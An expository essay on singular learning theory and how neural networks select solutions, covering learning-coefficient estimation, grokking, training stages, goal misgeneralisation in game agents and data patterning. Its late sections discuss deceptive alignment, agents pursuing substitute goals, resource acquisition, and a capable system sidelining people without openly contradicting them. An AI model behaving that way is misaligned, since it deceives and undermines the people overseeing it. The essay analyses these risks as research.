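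The geometry also depends on the universal machine. One could build a machine that recognises a certain piece of code and looks up its result in a table, so that errors in that piece would not affect the loss. Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a constant from one universal machine to another, but Murfet and Troiani know of no comparable result for λ. They add that the lower-order terms of the free energy may matter a good deal for programs.

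### Learning as a search for programs

If networks learn programs, which notion of simplicity applies affects what they learn in practice. Zach Furman argues in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) that deep learning works because it tractably searches for simple algorithms built from reusable parts. On this view, it seeks the same kind of object as Solomonoff's ideal learner, although gradient descent works very differently from a search through all programs.

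One of Furman's main examples is a small transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 113. It trains on only a fraction of the 12,769 possible pairs, such as 30 per cent. The network soon gets all the training pairs right but does no better than chance on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs rises to nearly 100 per cent over a few thousand training steps.

Around the time of the jump, a regular structure appears in the weights. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds numbers by adding their angles. To choose an answer c for the sum a + b, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for several frequencies k. The cosines all equal 1 when c is correct, and they partly cancel when it is wrong. Storing just the training answers in a table would instead take about 26,000 bits, or 6.8 bits for each of some 3,800 pairs.

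Furman also cites the image classifier InceptionV1, in which researchers traced a car detector back to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. These cases show that networks can learn compact procedures but, as Furman says, not that they always do so or that training consistently favours simplicity. Researchers also report mainly the mechanisms they managed to decipher, so their reports give little evidence about the rest of a network.

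In a separate comment, Furman agreed that the map from parameters to functions strongly favours simple functions, "basically for SLT reasons", but warned that the claim can become a tautology. If a function's simplicity just means its share of parameter space, random networks favour simple functions by definition. The Boolean experiments avoid this problem because Mingard and colleagues measured complexity from each function's outputs alone.

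## Whether gradient descent selects the solutions that Bayesian theory favours

Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian posteriors, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. The posterior can shift its weight between two regions of parameter space however far apart they are, whereas gradient descent has to travel from one to the other. Lau and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that λ's role in determining which solutions a learner favours is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to gradient descent.

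Two results suggest some connection between gradient descent and Bayesian inference. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so the parameters keep jittering even when the loss has nearly stopped falling. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* cites earlier work showing that, with a constant step size, this jitter often resembles sampling from a flattened posterior. Levine mentions Khan and Rue's derivation of SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian updating rule. Neither result proves that training ends where the posterior concentrates, and Levine calls whether it does a central open question.

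### Estimating λ in a trained network

Nobody can resolve the singularities of a network with millions of parameters by hand, so testing the theory on real networks requires an estimate of λ. Lau and colleagues start from Watanabe's result that, if one raises the likelihood to a power β, the average of nK(w) is about λ/β. Multiplying by β, and measuring the excess loss from the trained parameter w*, gives their estimator:

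λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n

The average E runs over parameters near w*, drawn with a density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

The term with γ keeps the samples close to w*. If small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, the sampled parameters fit the data almost as well as w* and the estimate is low.

The samples come from Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. Starting from w*, each step changes w by

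−(ε/2)(nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)) + Gaussian noise of variance ε.

The slope pulls w downhill, the tether pulls it back towards w*, and the noise pushes it in random directions. If ε is small and the run is long, the time w spends in each region is proportional to that region's probability. The estimator averages the losses from all but the early steps. Because the slope is computed from a small batch of examples, each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

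A single direction shows what this procedure measures. Suppose the loss rises as ½hw² away from w* = 0. The sampled values of w then have variance 1/(nβh + γ), and the direction adds

½ × nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate. With 500 observations and γ = 1, a direction with h = 1 adds 0.49, close to the exact value of ½. A direction with h = 0.001 adds only 0.04, although its exact contribution is also ½. With a million observations it would add 0.49 as well. The estimator therefore treats a direction as flat if the data are too few to reveal its curvature.

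The loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1 has λ = ½ but looks like w⁴ except very close to its minimum. Without a tether, the estimator would give 0.27 at 1,000 observations and 0.44 at a million. The estimate of 0.27 is far from λ, but it is a better guide than λ to how the posterior behaves with 1,000 observations.

### How reliable the estimates are

The main check on estimates of the learning coefficient uses deep linear networks, because a formula Miki Aoyagi published in 2024 gives the exact values for them. These networks multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. Lau and colleagues generated more than 500 such networks, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely followed the exact values across the whole range. The estimates stayed accurate when estimation started from a solution found by SGD instead of the true parameter.

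The comparison is imperfect because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest local coefficient among all the best parameters, while the estimator measures the coefficient at one of them. Lau and colleagues didn't expect the two to differ much in these networks but could not rule it out. In the linear network with 26 parameters, solutions that compute the same function can have different local coefficients, such as 7 and 21/2.

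The estimator depends heavily on its settings. If ε is too small, the sampler explores too little and the estimate comes out too low. If ε is too large, the estimate comes out too high or the run diverges. If the tether is too strong, the estimate barely reflects the shape of the loss. Larger models generally need smaller steps and therefore longer runs, so the settings must be retuned for each size. The estimate can also be negative, which λ cannot be, when the sampler reaches a point with lower loss than w*. Such cases were rare in one set of experiments, and Lau and colleagues removed them by hand.

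Estimates of the learning coefficient can be misleading even for a regular model. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to 500 data points and obtained estimates well below half the number of coefficients. This is probably because high powers of x are almost indistinguishable on a short interval, which leaves many directions with too little curvature to detect from 500 observations. The paper's explanation is that different polynomials become equal when the inputs are restricted to a short interval, but two different polynomials can't agree on an entire interval. For linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units, the paper's estimates followed the shape of the theoretical curve r(200 − r)/2 but were roughly 13 per cent too low.

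Negative estimates are a particular problem when tracking λ during training, because the network is usually still on a slope. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the simplest case, an exactly linear loss with slope g. If the tether lets the samples spread over a distance r, the standard estimate is −(nβ)²r²|g|². With nβ = 1,000 and r = 0.1, a slope of 0.01 gives an estimate of −1, and a slope of 0.1 gives −100.

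Cai builds on a 2019 method that uses the variance of the loss rather than its mean. By the volume law, when the multiplicity is 1, nβK(w) approximately follows a gamma distribution with shape λ, whose mean and variance both equal λ. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance, so the method doesn't need the reference value L(w*). However, evaluating the loss on small batches adds random variation, which inflates the variance. Cai corrects for this by evaluating the loss on several batches at each sampled parameter, estimating the added variance from how much the results differ, and subtracting it.

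Correcting the variance for batch noise can reverse a conclusion. In five small networks trained on handwritten digits, the uncorrected variance fell between the 40th and the 100th pass through the data in every run, but the corrected variance reached a low point in mid-training and then rose in all five. At the 40th pass, batch noise accounted for 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance. The method doesn't correct errors in the sampling itself, and a slope still affects the result. In the linear case, the variance is +(nβ)²r²|g|², which is the same size as the error in the standard estimate but positive.

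### Stages in training

The most direct evidence about which solutions SGD selects comes from varying the amount of noise in its steps. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different step sizes, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of λ and higher accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The true λ of these networks is unknown, so only the comparison between runs is meaningful. The lower estimates could also reflect generally flatter regions of the loss landscape rather than a lower λ, because the estimator undercounts directions with low curvature.

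Another experiment compared SGD with an optimiser designed to minimise the local free energy, on a network with 1.9 million parameters. Both reached solutions with estimated learning coefficients of around 1,000, far below half the parameter count. The second optimiser's estimates were lower, so SGD did not find the most degenerate solutions available.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimate λ̂ throughout training in two small transformers, one with about 3 million parameters that learned to predict text and one with about 50,000 that learned a regression task. They smoothed the curve of λ̂ against the logarithm of training time and divided training into stages at the curve's plateaus.

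The plateaus separated five stages in the language model's training. In the first, the model learned which word fragments tend to follow which others, and in the second, it learned common longer sequences. In the next two, it formed a circuit that finds where the current fragment appeared earlier and predicts that what followed it then will follow it again. The regression model first learned the best guess it could make without using the examples in its input, then learned to use those examples, and finally specialised to the kind of data it saw in training. Similar stages appeared with other random starting points. Statistics based on the Hessian didn't clearly show the boundaries between the regression model's stages.

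These results show that λ̂ can detect changes inside a network that may not be visible in the loss curve. They don't show that degeneracy causes the changes, and the published version of Hoogland and colleagues' paper replaces "Drives" in the title with "and". When a new circuit forms, the shape of the loss around the network's parameters changes, whatever caused the circuit to form. Testing the theory's account of selection would require estimating the free energy of the competing solutions in advance and predicting which one training reaches. Hoogland and colleagues describe the link with Bayesian inference as an analogy that still needs explaining.

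### From a general solution to a memorised one

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a test, because both competing solutions are known exactly. Each input to the transformer is a sequence of up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight numbers and y is t·x plus noise. The hidden list t, called the task, also has eight numbers and stays the same within a sequence. The transformer has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. Each task comes from a fixed set of M tasks drawn at random before training.

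One way to solve the problem is to memorise the list. The network then checks how well each of the M tasks fits the pairs seen so far, and averages the tasks with weights

exp(−Σ(y − t·x)²/(2σ²)),

where σ² is the noise variance. This gives the lowest possible average error on sequences made from the list. The other way is ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the estimate of t towards zero. It ignores the list, so it works equally well for tasks that the network has never met. When M is large, the two methods give nearly the same predictions.

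They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters at values of M from 1 to 32,768, and also with a new task for every sequence. At intermediate values of M, the error on new tasks fell and then rose. The network approached ridge regression, then moved away from it towards the memorised list.

Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between accuracy and complexity in the free energy formula. Ridge regression is less accurate but simpler, so it is favoured early, and the memorising solution is favoured once accuracy matters more. They report that their estimates of λ support this explanation. The trade-off would also explain why the effect appears only at intermediate M. A list of M tasks contains 8M numbers, so the memorising solution becomes more complex as M grows, while its gain in accuracy over ridge regression shrinks. The network can memorise a very short list almost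 immediately, but for a very long list the gain in accuracy may never outweigh the added complexity.

The weakest step in the argument is from data to training time. In the formula, accuracy counts for more as the number of observations n grows, but here the number of training steps grows, and no theorem shows that steps play the role of n. A simpler account would be that gradient descent learns ridge regression faster than the more accurate solution. Carroll and colleagues cite models of this kind for a related classification task, in which a network learns to use its context sooner than it memorises the labels. Both accounts predict the same order of events, so separating them would require a case where the simpler solution is slower to learn.

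### Grokking

Grokking is nearly such a case. A network groks when it fits its training data early, predicts new examples badly for a long time and then abruptly starts to predict them well. Furman describes an example, a transformer that learned addition modulo 113. The training loss is already low when the improvement comes, so grokking differs from a sudden fall in that loss.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* studies addition modulo 53 in a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their inputs. Across 100 runs from different starting points, the λ estimated from the training examples alone rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy stayed the same and held-out accuracy rose sharply. The total curvature of the loss followed a similar path until grokking was over, but then rose while the estimated λ kept falling.

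This pattern is consistent with a move from a memorising solution to a more degenerate one that generalises. If both solutions fit the training data equally well, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ from the start, apart from constants, so it doesn't explain a long delay. The study uses the theory to identify which solution a Bayesian would prefer, and leaves the timing to be explained by the training dynamics.

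The study's formulas do not establish that the generalising solution has the lower λ. For this network, they give a λ of between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising solution and about 80,900 for a generic generalising one. The first two figures assume that the hidden units' incoming weights are frozen, so they describe a smaller model and aren't directly comparable with the third. The third figure would fall in proportion if the trained network effectively used fewer units, but the network would have to use only about a third of them to bring the figure below 27,100. The study also found that the final estimate of λ grew in proportion to the network's width, which suggests that wide networks do use their extra units. The case that λ falls during grokking therefore rests on the measured curve, which is subject to the difficulties of estimating λ in a network whose weights are still changing.

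Weight decay is another possible cause. *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, an informal note from the mid-2020s, argues that grokking happens almost only when training penalises large weights. On this view, the generalising circuit forms slowly but eventually dominates because it produces stronger outputs for the same total weight. The networks in the study were trained with a small weight penalty, which the estimate of λ leaves out.

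Lakkapragada tried to predict the delay before networks grok from the change in free energy, by analogy with chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and the change in free energy was only weakly related to the logarithm of the delay. A second test, on 60 copies of the small network that arranges its inputs as polygons, was inconclusive because the direction of the relationship depended on how the analysis detected transitions. The weak result is not surprising, because the rate of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which the difference in energy between those states does not determine. Lakkapragada names measuring such barriers as the next step.

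The paper also mentions an unpublished trial in which a wide ReLU network that memorised its data had a lower estimated λ than a compact model that generalised. The two models had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't show which solution would be selected in either one. But it is a reason not to treat a low λ as a sign of generalisation across different kinds of model.

### Noise that drifts towards singular points

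A mathematical reason for noisy training to prefer degenerate solutions appeared in August 2026. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, asks what happens after training has reached zero loss on a fixed data set, if noise keeps pushing the parameter around. The model is Langevin dynamics in continuous time,

dX = −(1/η)∇L(X) dt + √2 dB,

where η is the learning rate and B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. When η is small, the first term keeps the parameter very close to the set of zero loss, and the question becomes how it moves along that set.

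For the crossing, a²b², suppose the parameter is on the axis b = 0 at distance a from the origin. Moving a distance b off the axis raises the loss by a²b², so the valley around the axis has a width proportional to 1/a and widens towards the origin. Noise constantly pushes b off the axis, and the slope that brings it back also pushes the parameter slightly towards the origin. On average this produces a drift of −1/a, whose size grows without limit as the parameter gets closer. In the limit the parameter reaches the origin and stays there.

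On the loss a⁴b², the dynamics favour a lower λ. The zero set consists of the same two axes, but λ is ½ on the axis b = 0 and ¼ on the axis a = 0. On the axis b = 0, the parameter drifts towards the origin at −2/a, twice as strongly as before. It then gets trapped on the axis a = 0 and moves randomly along it indefinitely.

Larsson generalises this picture to any analytic loss by ranking the points of the zero set by λ and, where λ is equal, by multiplicity. The limiting motion stays among points with the same λ and multiplicity until it reaches more singular ones, and it then doesn't return. It should end at the most singular points connected to its starting point by a continuous path in the zero set. This favours degenerate solutions less strongly than the posterior does, because a more degenerate ridge has no influence if it isn't connected to the first.

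Larsson derives only a candidate for the limiting motion and leaves open whether the actual process converges to it. The analysis also requires small steps, which make the drift slow. In the crossing example, half of all runs that start at distance 1 would reach the origin by time 0.36. One unit of time corresponds to 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate, so this would take about 3,600 steps at η = 0.01 and about 360,000 at η = 0.001.

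A more serious limitation is that Larsson assumes the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point, while in SGD it comes from differences between examples. If a network trained with squared error fits every example exactly, the slope is zero on every batch, so SGD without added noise or weight decay stops. Contrary to Larsson, the informal note claims that "nothing interesting ever happens during a random walk on a loss min surface". The note is right about plain SGD when the fit is exact and the loss is squared error, but Larsson's calculation gives a specific reason to doubt the claim when noise persists during training.

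### Comparing training with random sampling

One can also test the Bayesian picture without measuring λ, by checking whether training finds the same functions as random sampling. Mingard et al. did this in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021). They trained networks many times and counted how often each pattern of answers on a set of test examples occurred. Then they estimated how often the same pattern would occur if one drew weights at random and kept only those that fit the training data. The two sets of probabilities agreed well over many orders of magnitude.

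If that result holds generally, the shape of parameter space mostly determines which solution training finds, and the choice of training method matters little. But direct sampling is feasible only for the smallest problems, so the comparison relied largely on an approximation that treats networks as infinitely wide. The agreement also concerned the most probable patterns on small test sets, so rarer behaviour could still differ.

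In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) compared networks trained by SGD with randomly sampled networks, using small training sets. Making the networks wider improved generalisation only in those trained by SGD, so they attribute that benefit to the training method. Making them deeper reduced generalisation about equally in both groups, which points to the architecture. Bayesian sampling therefore predicts the effect of depth but not that of width.

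Like the Boolean experiments, these comparisons concern volumes of parameter space and don't bear directly on λ.

### Solutions that training cannot easily reach

*a few thoughts on hyperparams* raises the more basic objection that we can't tell from a solution's neighbourhood whether training will get there. Two craters in a loss landscape can have identical bottoms, and so the same λ, but if one has a long valley leading into it, far more starting points will drain into that one. In a network, a circuit has such a valley leading to it if each part lowers the loss as soon as it forms, but not if the parts are useless until all of them are in place.

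Gradient descent can take very different times to reach solutions with the same λ. One example is a model with k weights that outputs their product, w₁w₂…w_k, and is trained towards a target of 1 with half the squared error as its loss. For every k, the exact solutions form a smooth surface with λ = ½ at every point. If all the weights start at 0.01 and follow gradient flow, they reach 0.5 after about 4 units of time for k = 2, about 98 for k = 3 and about 5,000 for k = 4. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the other weights, so when the weights start small, they grow more slowly if there are more of them.

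The note also argues that gradient descent does not find the best solutions. Different runs usually end with similar losses, but the note explains how this could happen without the runs reaching the optimum. If training has some chance of forming each of many small circuits, about the same total number will form in every run, just as 1,000 coin tosses almost always give close to 500 heads. The note makes an exception for the training loss of very large networks, which often does reach its minimum.

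In a reply quoted with the note, Simon Pepin Lehalleur accepts that it rules out naively identifying SGD with Watanabe's Bayesian process, but says that nobody has claimed this for realistic networks. The more modest hope is that the geometry of the loss still controls which circuits develop and in what order, with λ as the most important measure but not the only one. On Pepin Lehalleur's reading of the note, the path of training strongly affects the weights it reaches but has very little effect on the functions they compute.

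### Saddle points, where λ has no definition

That more modest hope depends on a version of λ that applies along the path as well as at its end. Levine's open problem "Opposing staircases" shows that no such version has been defined yet, even for linear networks.

In a linear network with two layers, the relationship to be learned breaks up into independent components, called modes, each with a strength s. For a suitable start, a result of Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli gives the amount a of each mode that the network has learned:

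τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the speed of learning. If τ = 1 and a starts at 0.001, a mode of strength 2 is half learned at time 1.9 and a mode of strength 1 at time 3.5. With a smaller start the two events are further apart, and the loss falls in steps, with a long plateau before each one.

A Bayesian learner would also pick up the strongest modes first, since they improve the fit most and so outweigh their added complexity after fewer observations. Gradient descent and Bayesian learning therefore pick up the modes in the same order, but for different reasons. A matching order, like the one seen in the small transformers, is thus weak evidence that training minimises free energy.

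Each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions. The volume that defines the local learning coefficient doesn't shrink to zero there as the tolerance ε goes to zero, because it always includes nearby parameters with lower loss. Levine asks for a quantity that makes sense at saddle points, and for a proof or refutation of the claim that it increases each time the loss drops.

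One candidate that Levine suggests uses the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and takes the exponent of ε as this volume shrinks. This causes trouble even in the smallest example, the loss (1 − ab)². The origin is a saddle, and near it the loss differs from the saddle's by about −2ab. The area where |2ab| is at most ε shrinks like ε log(1/ε), so the candidate equals 1. At the solutions, where ab = 1, λ is ½, so the candidate falls from 1 to ½ as the loss falls.

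The same difficulty arises at any saddle. A surface of equal loss separates nearby parameters with higher loss from those with lower loss, and the volume of the band around that surface shrinks no faster than ε. The candidate therefore cannot exceed 1 at a saddle, however many parameters the network has, whereas λ at the final solution can be in the thousands. Levine proposes running the estimator of Lau and colleagues along a simulated staircase as a first check. The estimator returns a number at a saddle, but the sampler can move to lower loss from there, which is when its estimates turn negative.

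## Generalisation when several solutions fit the training data

Watanabe's λ/n law covers in-distribution generalisation, which is success on new observations from the same source as the training data. It places no limit on errors for new kinds of input, where success is called out-of-distribution generalisation. For example, different parameter settings of the four-parameter network can fit its three training inputs perfectly and still give different outputs at x = 3.

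The law gives a weak guarantee for inputs that are rare in training. If the model can represent the source exactly, the expected error is an average of non-negative errors on each possible input, weighted by how often the input occurs. So if one kind of input makes up a fraction f of the data, the average error on that kind is at most about λ/(nf), which grows without limit as f approaches zero. For the linear network with λ = 7, the error after 1,000 examples could be as high as 0.7 nats on inputs that make up 1% of the data, a hundred times the overall expected error.

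Even when the test data come from the training distribution, the law applies only to predictions averaged over the posterior. Muta and Imaizumi point out that the link between a single trained network's local learning coefficient and its generalisation is supported by experiments but has no theoretical guarantee.

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data can't show how a network behaves on other inputs. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* gives deceptive alignment as the classic example, where a model behaves exactly like an aligned one during training and differently once people rely on it.

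### The agent that learned to move right

The standard example of out-of-distribution failure comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. The agent started at the left of each level and got a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but seems to pursue a different goal.

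*CoinRun* (2023) compares a similar agent with a script that only cycles through three rightward moves. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and the script in 55.50 per cent. The agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

When the coin is always on the right, "move right" and "reach the coin" earn the same reward, so no amount of such training data can distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

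Varying the reward's position was less effective in a maze game, where the reward was a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right of the maze, so heading for the corner did not always work. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This case is closer to the trade-off in the free energy formula, because the simpler strategy now loses some reward.

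Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn such substitute goals because these are easier to learn than the intended goal, as they either depend on simpler features or provide more frequent rewards. But they did not measure λ, and it may not determine which goal an agent learns. Levine poses as an open problem a one-dimensional version of the coin game in which a network learns to imitate perfect play. Levine reports that, for linear policies, the input encoding determines which goal the agent follows, regardless of the random starting weights.

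Two weights are enough to show this. Suppose the log-odds of moving right are

up + vqs,

where u and v are the weights, s is +1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and the positive numbers p and q set the strengths of the two input signals. In training s is always +1 and the correct move is always right. Each step of gradient descent then adds a positive multiple of (p, q) to the weights (u, v). The loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so these additions eventually swamp the starting values. When the coin is on the left, the log-odds of moving right therefore grow in proportion to p² − q². The agent runs away from the coin if p is larger than q and towards it if q is larger. The training loss depends only on up + vq, so it has the same shape around all weights with the same total, whichever goal they lead to. The local geometry of the loss cannot explain the choice.

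Levine lists the question as open for finite-width networks with a nonlinear layer, even when the network has two hidden units and the coin never moves.

### From simplicity to misalignment

In the coin game, the training data left the goal undetermined. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training could fail even when the data determine the intended behaviour completely. Their argument has four premises:

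1. The intended behaviour is complicated. Acting on human values takes many special rules, exceptions and subtle moral distinctions, so a network that does it has a high λ.
2. A simpler strategy with a lower λ has almost the same loss, because it gives the right answer on most training inputs.
3. The posterior prefers the simpler strategy as long as n/log n is less than the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss.
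4. Gradient descent behaves like the posterior, with the number of training steps in the role of n.

Training may therefore produce the simpler strategy, and perhaps stay with it, even though the specification is perfect and the intended behaviour is the unique best solution.

The premise about complexity is plausible but untested, since nobody has measured λ for an aligned solution. λ also measures degeneracy, not description length, so a long list of rules need not have a high λ. And a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may already represent human values in some form, in which case acting on them might add little complexity.

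How much the second premise matters depends on how many training examples distinguish the two strategies. Suppose a fraction f of the examples do, and on each of these the simpler strategy loses g nats. The difference in loss is then fg, and the intended behaviour takes over once the number of distinguishing examples, nf, exceeds

(difference in λ) × log n / g.

With a difference in λ of 1,000 and g = 5, this requires about 4,100 distinguishing examples in a data set of a billion and about 5,500 in a data set of a trillion. The outcome therefore depends much more on whether the data set contains a few thousand such examples than on its total size, even though they would make up only about five in a billion of the larger set. The posterior would soon stop favouring a simpler strategy that fails in common situations, but it could indefinitely favour one that fails only in situations nobody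 thought to include.

The third premise follows from Watanabe's formula when its conditions hold, although constants such as the prior weight of each region can greatly change when the switch occurs. The fourth is a hypothesis, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. Their main evidence is the transformer that first approached ridge regression and then memorised its list of tasks, but other accounts of training also predict this order.

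The argument therefore shows one way training could fail, but not how likely that is. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that engineers often compress finished models to run them on small devices, which trades some accuracy for lower complexity and might push a model back towards a shortcut. They also worry about strategies that are simple because the same pattern recurs throughout the training data, such as acquiring resources, which helps with almost any goal. A very capable system might also learn that human decisions are comparatively poor and start to sideline people without openly contradicting them.

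### Two rules for parentheses

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet test whether changing the training data can influence which of two known solutions a model learns. They use a task from earlier work by Li and colleagues, in which a small transformer reads up to 40 parentheses and decides whether they are correctly nested. For example, (()) is correctly nested, but )( is not, because the closing parenthesis comes before the opening one.

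The 200,000 training examples exclude every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but incorrect nesting, such as `)(`. Two rules therefore fit all the training data. The nested rule checks the order of the parentheses, and the equal-count rule checks only that the two totals match. A network that has learned the nested rule rejects the excluded sequences and scores close to 1 on them, while one that has learned the equal-count rule accepts them and scores close to 0.

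Wang and Murfet wanted to raise the λ of one rule relative to the other. For this they used susceptibilities, which measure how the loss around a solution responds to a small change in the data. The susceptibility of a training sequence x is

−Cov(L(w) − L(w*), ℓₓ(w) − L(w)),

where ℓₓ(w) is the loss on x and the covariance runs over parameters sampled near the trained network w*. A positive value means that giving x more weight raises the average loss of the sampled parameters, and hence, approximately, the estimate of λ. With many measurements and many sequences, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ, and a small change dh in the data weights changes the measurements by dμ = χ dh. Solving this equation backwards gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a chosen effect. For two solutions whose susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large overall, the answer is to change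 the weight of each sequence in proportion to the difference between its two susceptibilities.

The researchers computed susceptibilities for 1,024 sequences in 30 networks and compared the three networks that scored highest on the excluded cases with the three that scored lowest. Two types of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and at most points in the sequence, more closing than opening parentheses have appeared so far. Both rules reject both types, so adding them to the training data gives the network no information about which rule is right.

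Wang and Murfet replaced about a third of the incorrect examples with almost-nested sequences in one new data set, and about two thirds with almost-equal sequences in the other. On each data set, they then measured λ in 15 existing networks and trained 100 new ones.

| Training data | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on excluded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
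| More almost-nested sequences | higher for the nested rule | higher for the nested rule, almost unchanged for equal-count | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal sequences | higher for the equal-count rule | lower for both, most of all for the nested rule | 0.497 |

With almost-nested sequences, all 100 networks learned the equal-count rule, as predicted. With almost-equal sequences, more networks learned the nested rule, also as predicted, but the change made the nested rule simpler when it was meant to make the equal-count rule more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that the method may have failed because it assumes tiny changes in the data and these changes were large. They think almost-equal sequences had a smaller effect because they were already more common. About 3,700 of every 100,000 random sequences are almost-equal, compared with 500 that are almost-nested.

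The experiment is good evidence that training data on which two rules agree can still determine which of them a network learns, but it is weaker evidence about λ. If a solution fits every possible training sequence exactly, the excess loss is a frequency-weighted sum of non-negative terms, one per sequence. Both types of added sequence already occur in the original source, so adding more of them changes only the weights. The new excess loss therefore stays between two positive constant multiples of the old one, which leaves the exact λ unchanged.

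The estimates of λ can still change because they depend on curvature at a finite scale. With the sampling settings that Wang and Murfet used, a direction with curvature 1 adds 0.08 to the estimate and a direction with curvature 2 adds 0.14, although each contributes ½ to λ itself. Changes in curvature also affect the posterior. If the data determine 1,000 directions and the curvature doubles in all of them, the free energy rises by 347 nats. This increase is in the constant term of the free energy formula, not in λ log n.

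Another explanation doesn't involve the posterior. In most of the almost-equal sequences, closing parentheses come too early, which is the fault a network must detect to follow the nested rule. Adding these sequences gives the network more training in detecting it. In almost-nested sequences, nothing is wrong until the last two symbols, so they provide little training of this kind. This difference would produce the same two shifts. Sequences for which the two explanations predict opposite results could distinguish between them.

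The same paper reports an experiment on a language model with 3 million parameters. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to pick out words that continue a phrase from earlier in the text, and multiplied their weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4. The circuit that copies earlier phrases hardly formed when the multiplier was 0, and formed sooner when it was 2 or 4. This confirms that the measurements identify the right words, although one would expect a network to learn a skill more slowly when training stops rewarding it.

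### Cheese in the corner

The free energy formula concerns predictions, while an agent is trained on rewards. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Chris Elliott and colleagues adapt it by replacing the loss with the regret G(w), which is the best possible average reward minus the average reward of the agent with parameters w. Their generalised posterior is proportional to

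φ(w) exp(−nGₙ(w)),

where Gₙ(w) is an estimate of the regret from n episodes of play. They prove that the free energy of a region around a suitable minimum is nGₙ + λ log n plus smaller terms. The proof requires that no possible episode earns more than the best average reward from its starting position. This is true, for example, if actions have no random effects and the model contains a best policy.

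One test of the theory uses a simulated mouse that moves around an 11-by-11 grid to find cheese. Reaching the cheese at step T gives a reward of γ^(T−1), where γ is slightly below 1, so shorter paths earn more. In a fraction α of the episodes the cheese is in a random square, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. A network with 15 convolutional layers controls the mouse. The game has only 14,520 possible states, so the regret can be calculated exactly.

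At intermediate values of α, the agent typically went through three policies, with long plateaus between sudden changes. Over 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the estimated λ rose at each change:

| Policy | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Go to the corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
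| Go straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Regret fell at each change. A mouse that followed the second policy exactly would find the cheese whenever it was in the corner, but in only 29 per cent of the episodes with random placement. The best possible average reward in these settings is 0.86, and regret is 0.37 for the second policy and zero for the third.

The results fit the prediction that agents progress from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. Elliott and colleagues connect this with the coin game. If training had stopped after 2,000 steps in one of their runs, the agent would have pursued the corner, although its designers wanted it to pursue the cheese. They argue that this need not reflect a flaw in the optimiser, because a Bayesian learner with limited data could also prefer the simpler policy.

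Taken literally, the formula does not support that interpretation for this run. The last two policies differ by about 202 in estimated λ and by 0.37 in regret, so the posterior should switch between them after about 4,600 episodes. Yet the agent had not reached the third policy after 2,000 steps, each on a batch of episodes. If each batch contained at least three episodes, the agent had trained on at least 6,000, and gradient descent stayed with the simpler policy longer than the posterior would have.

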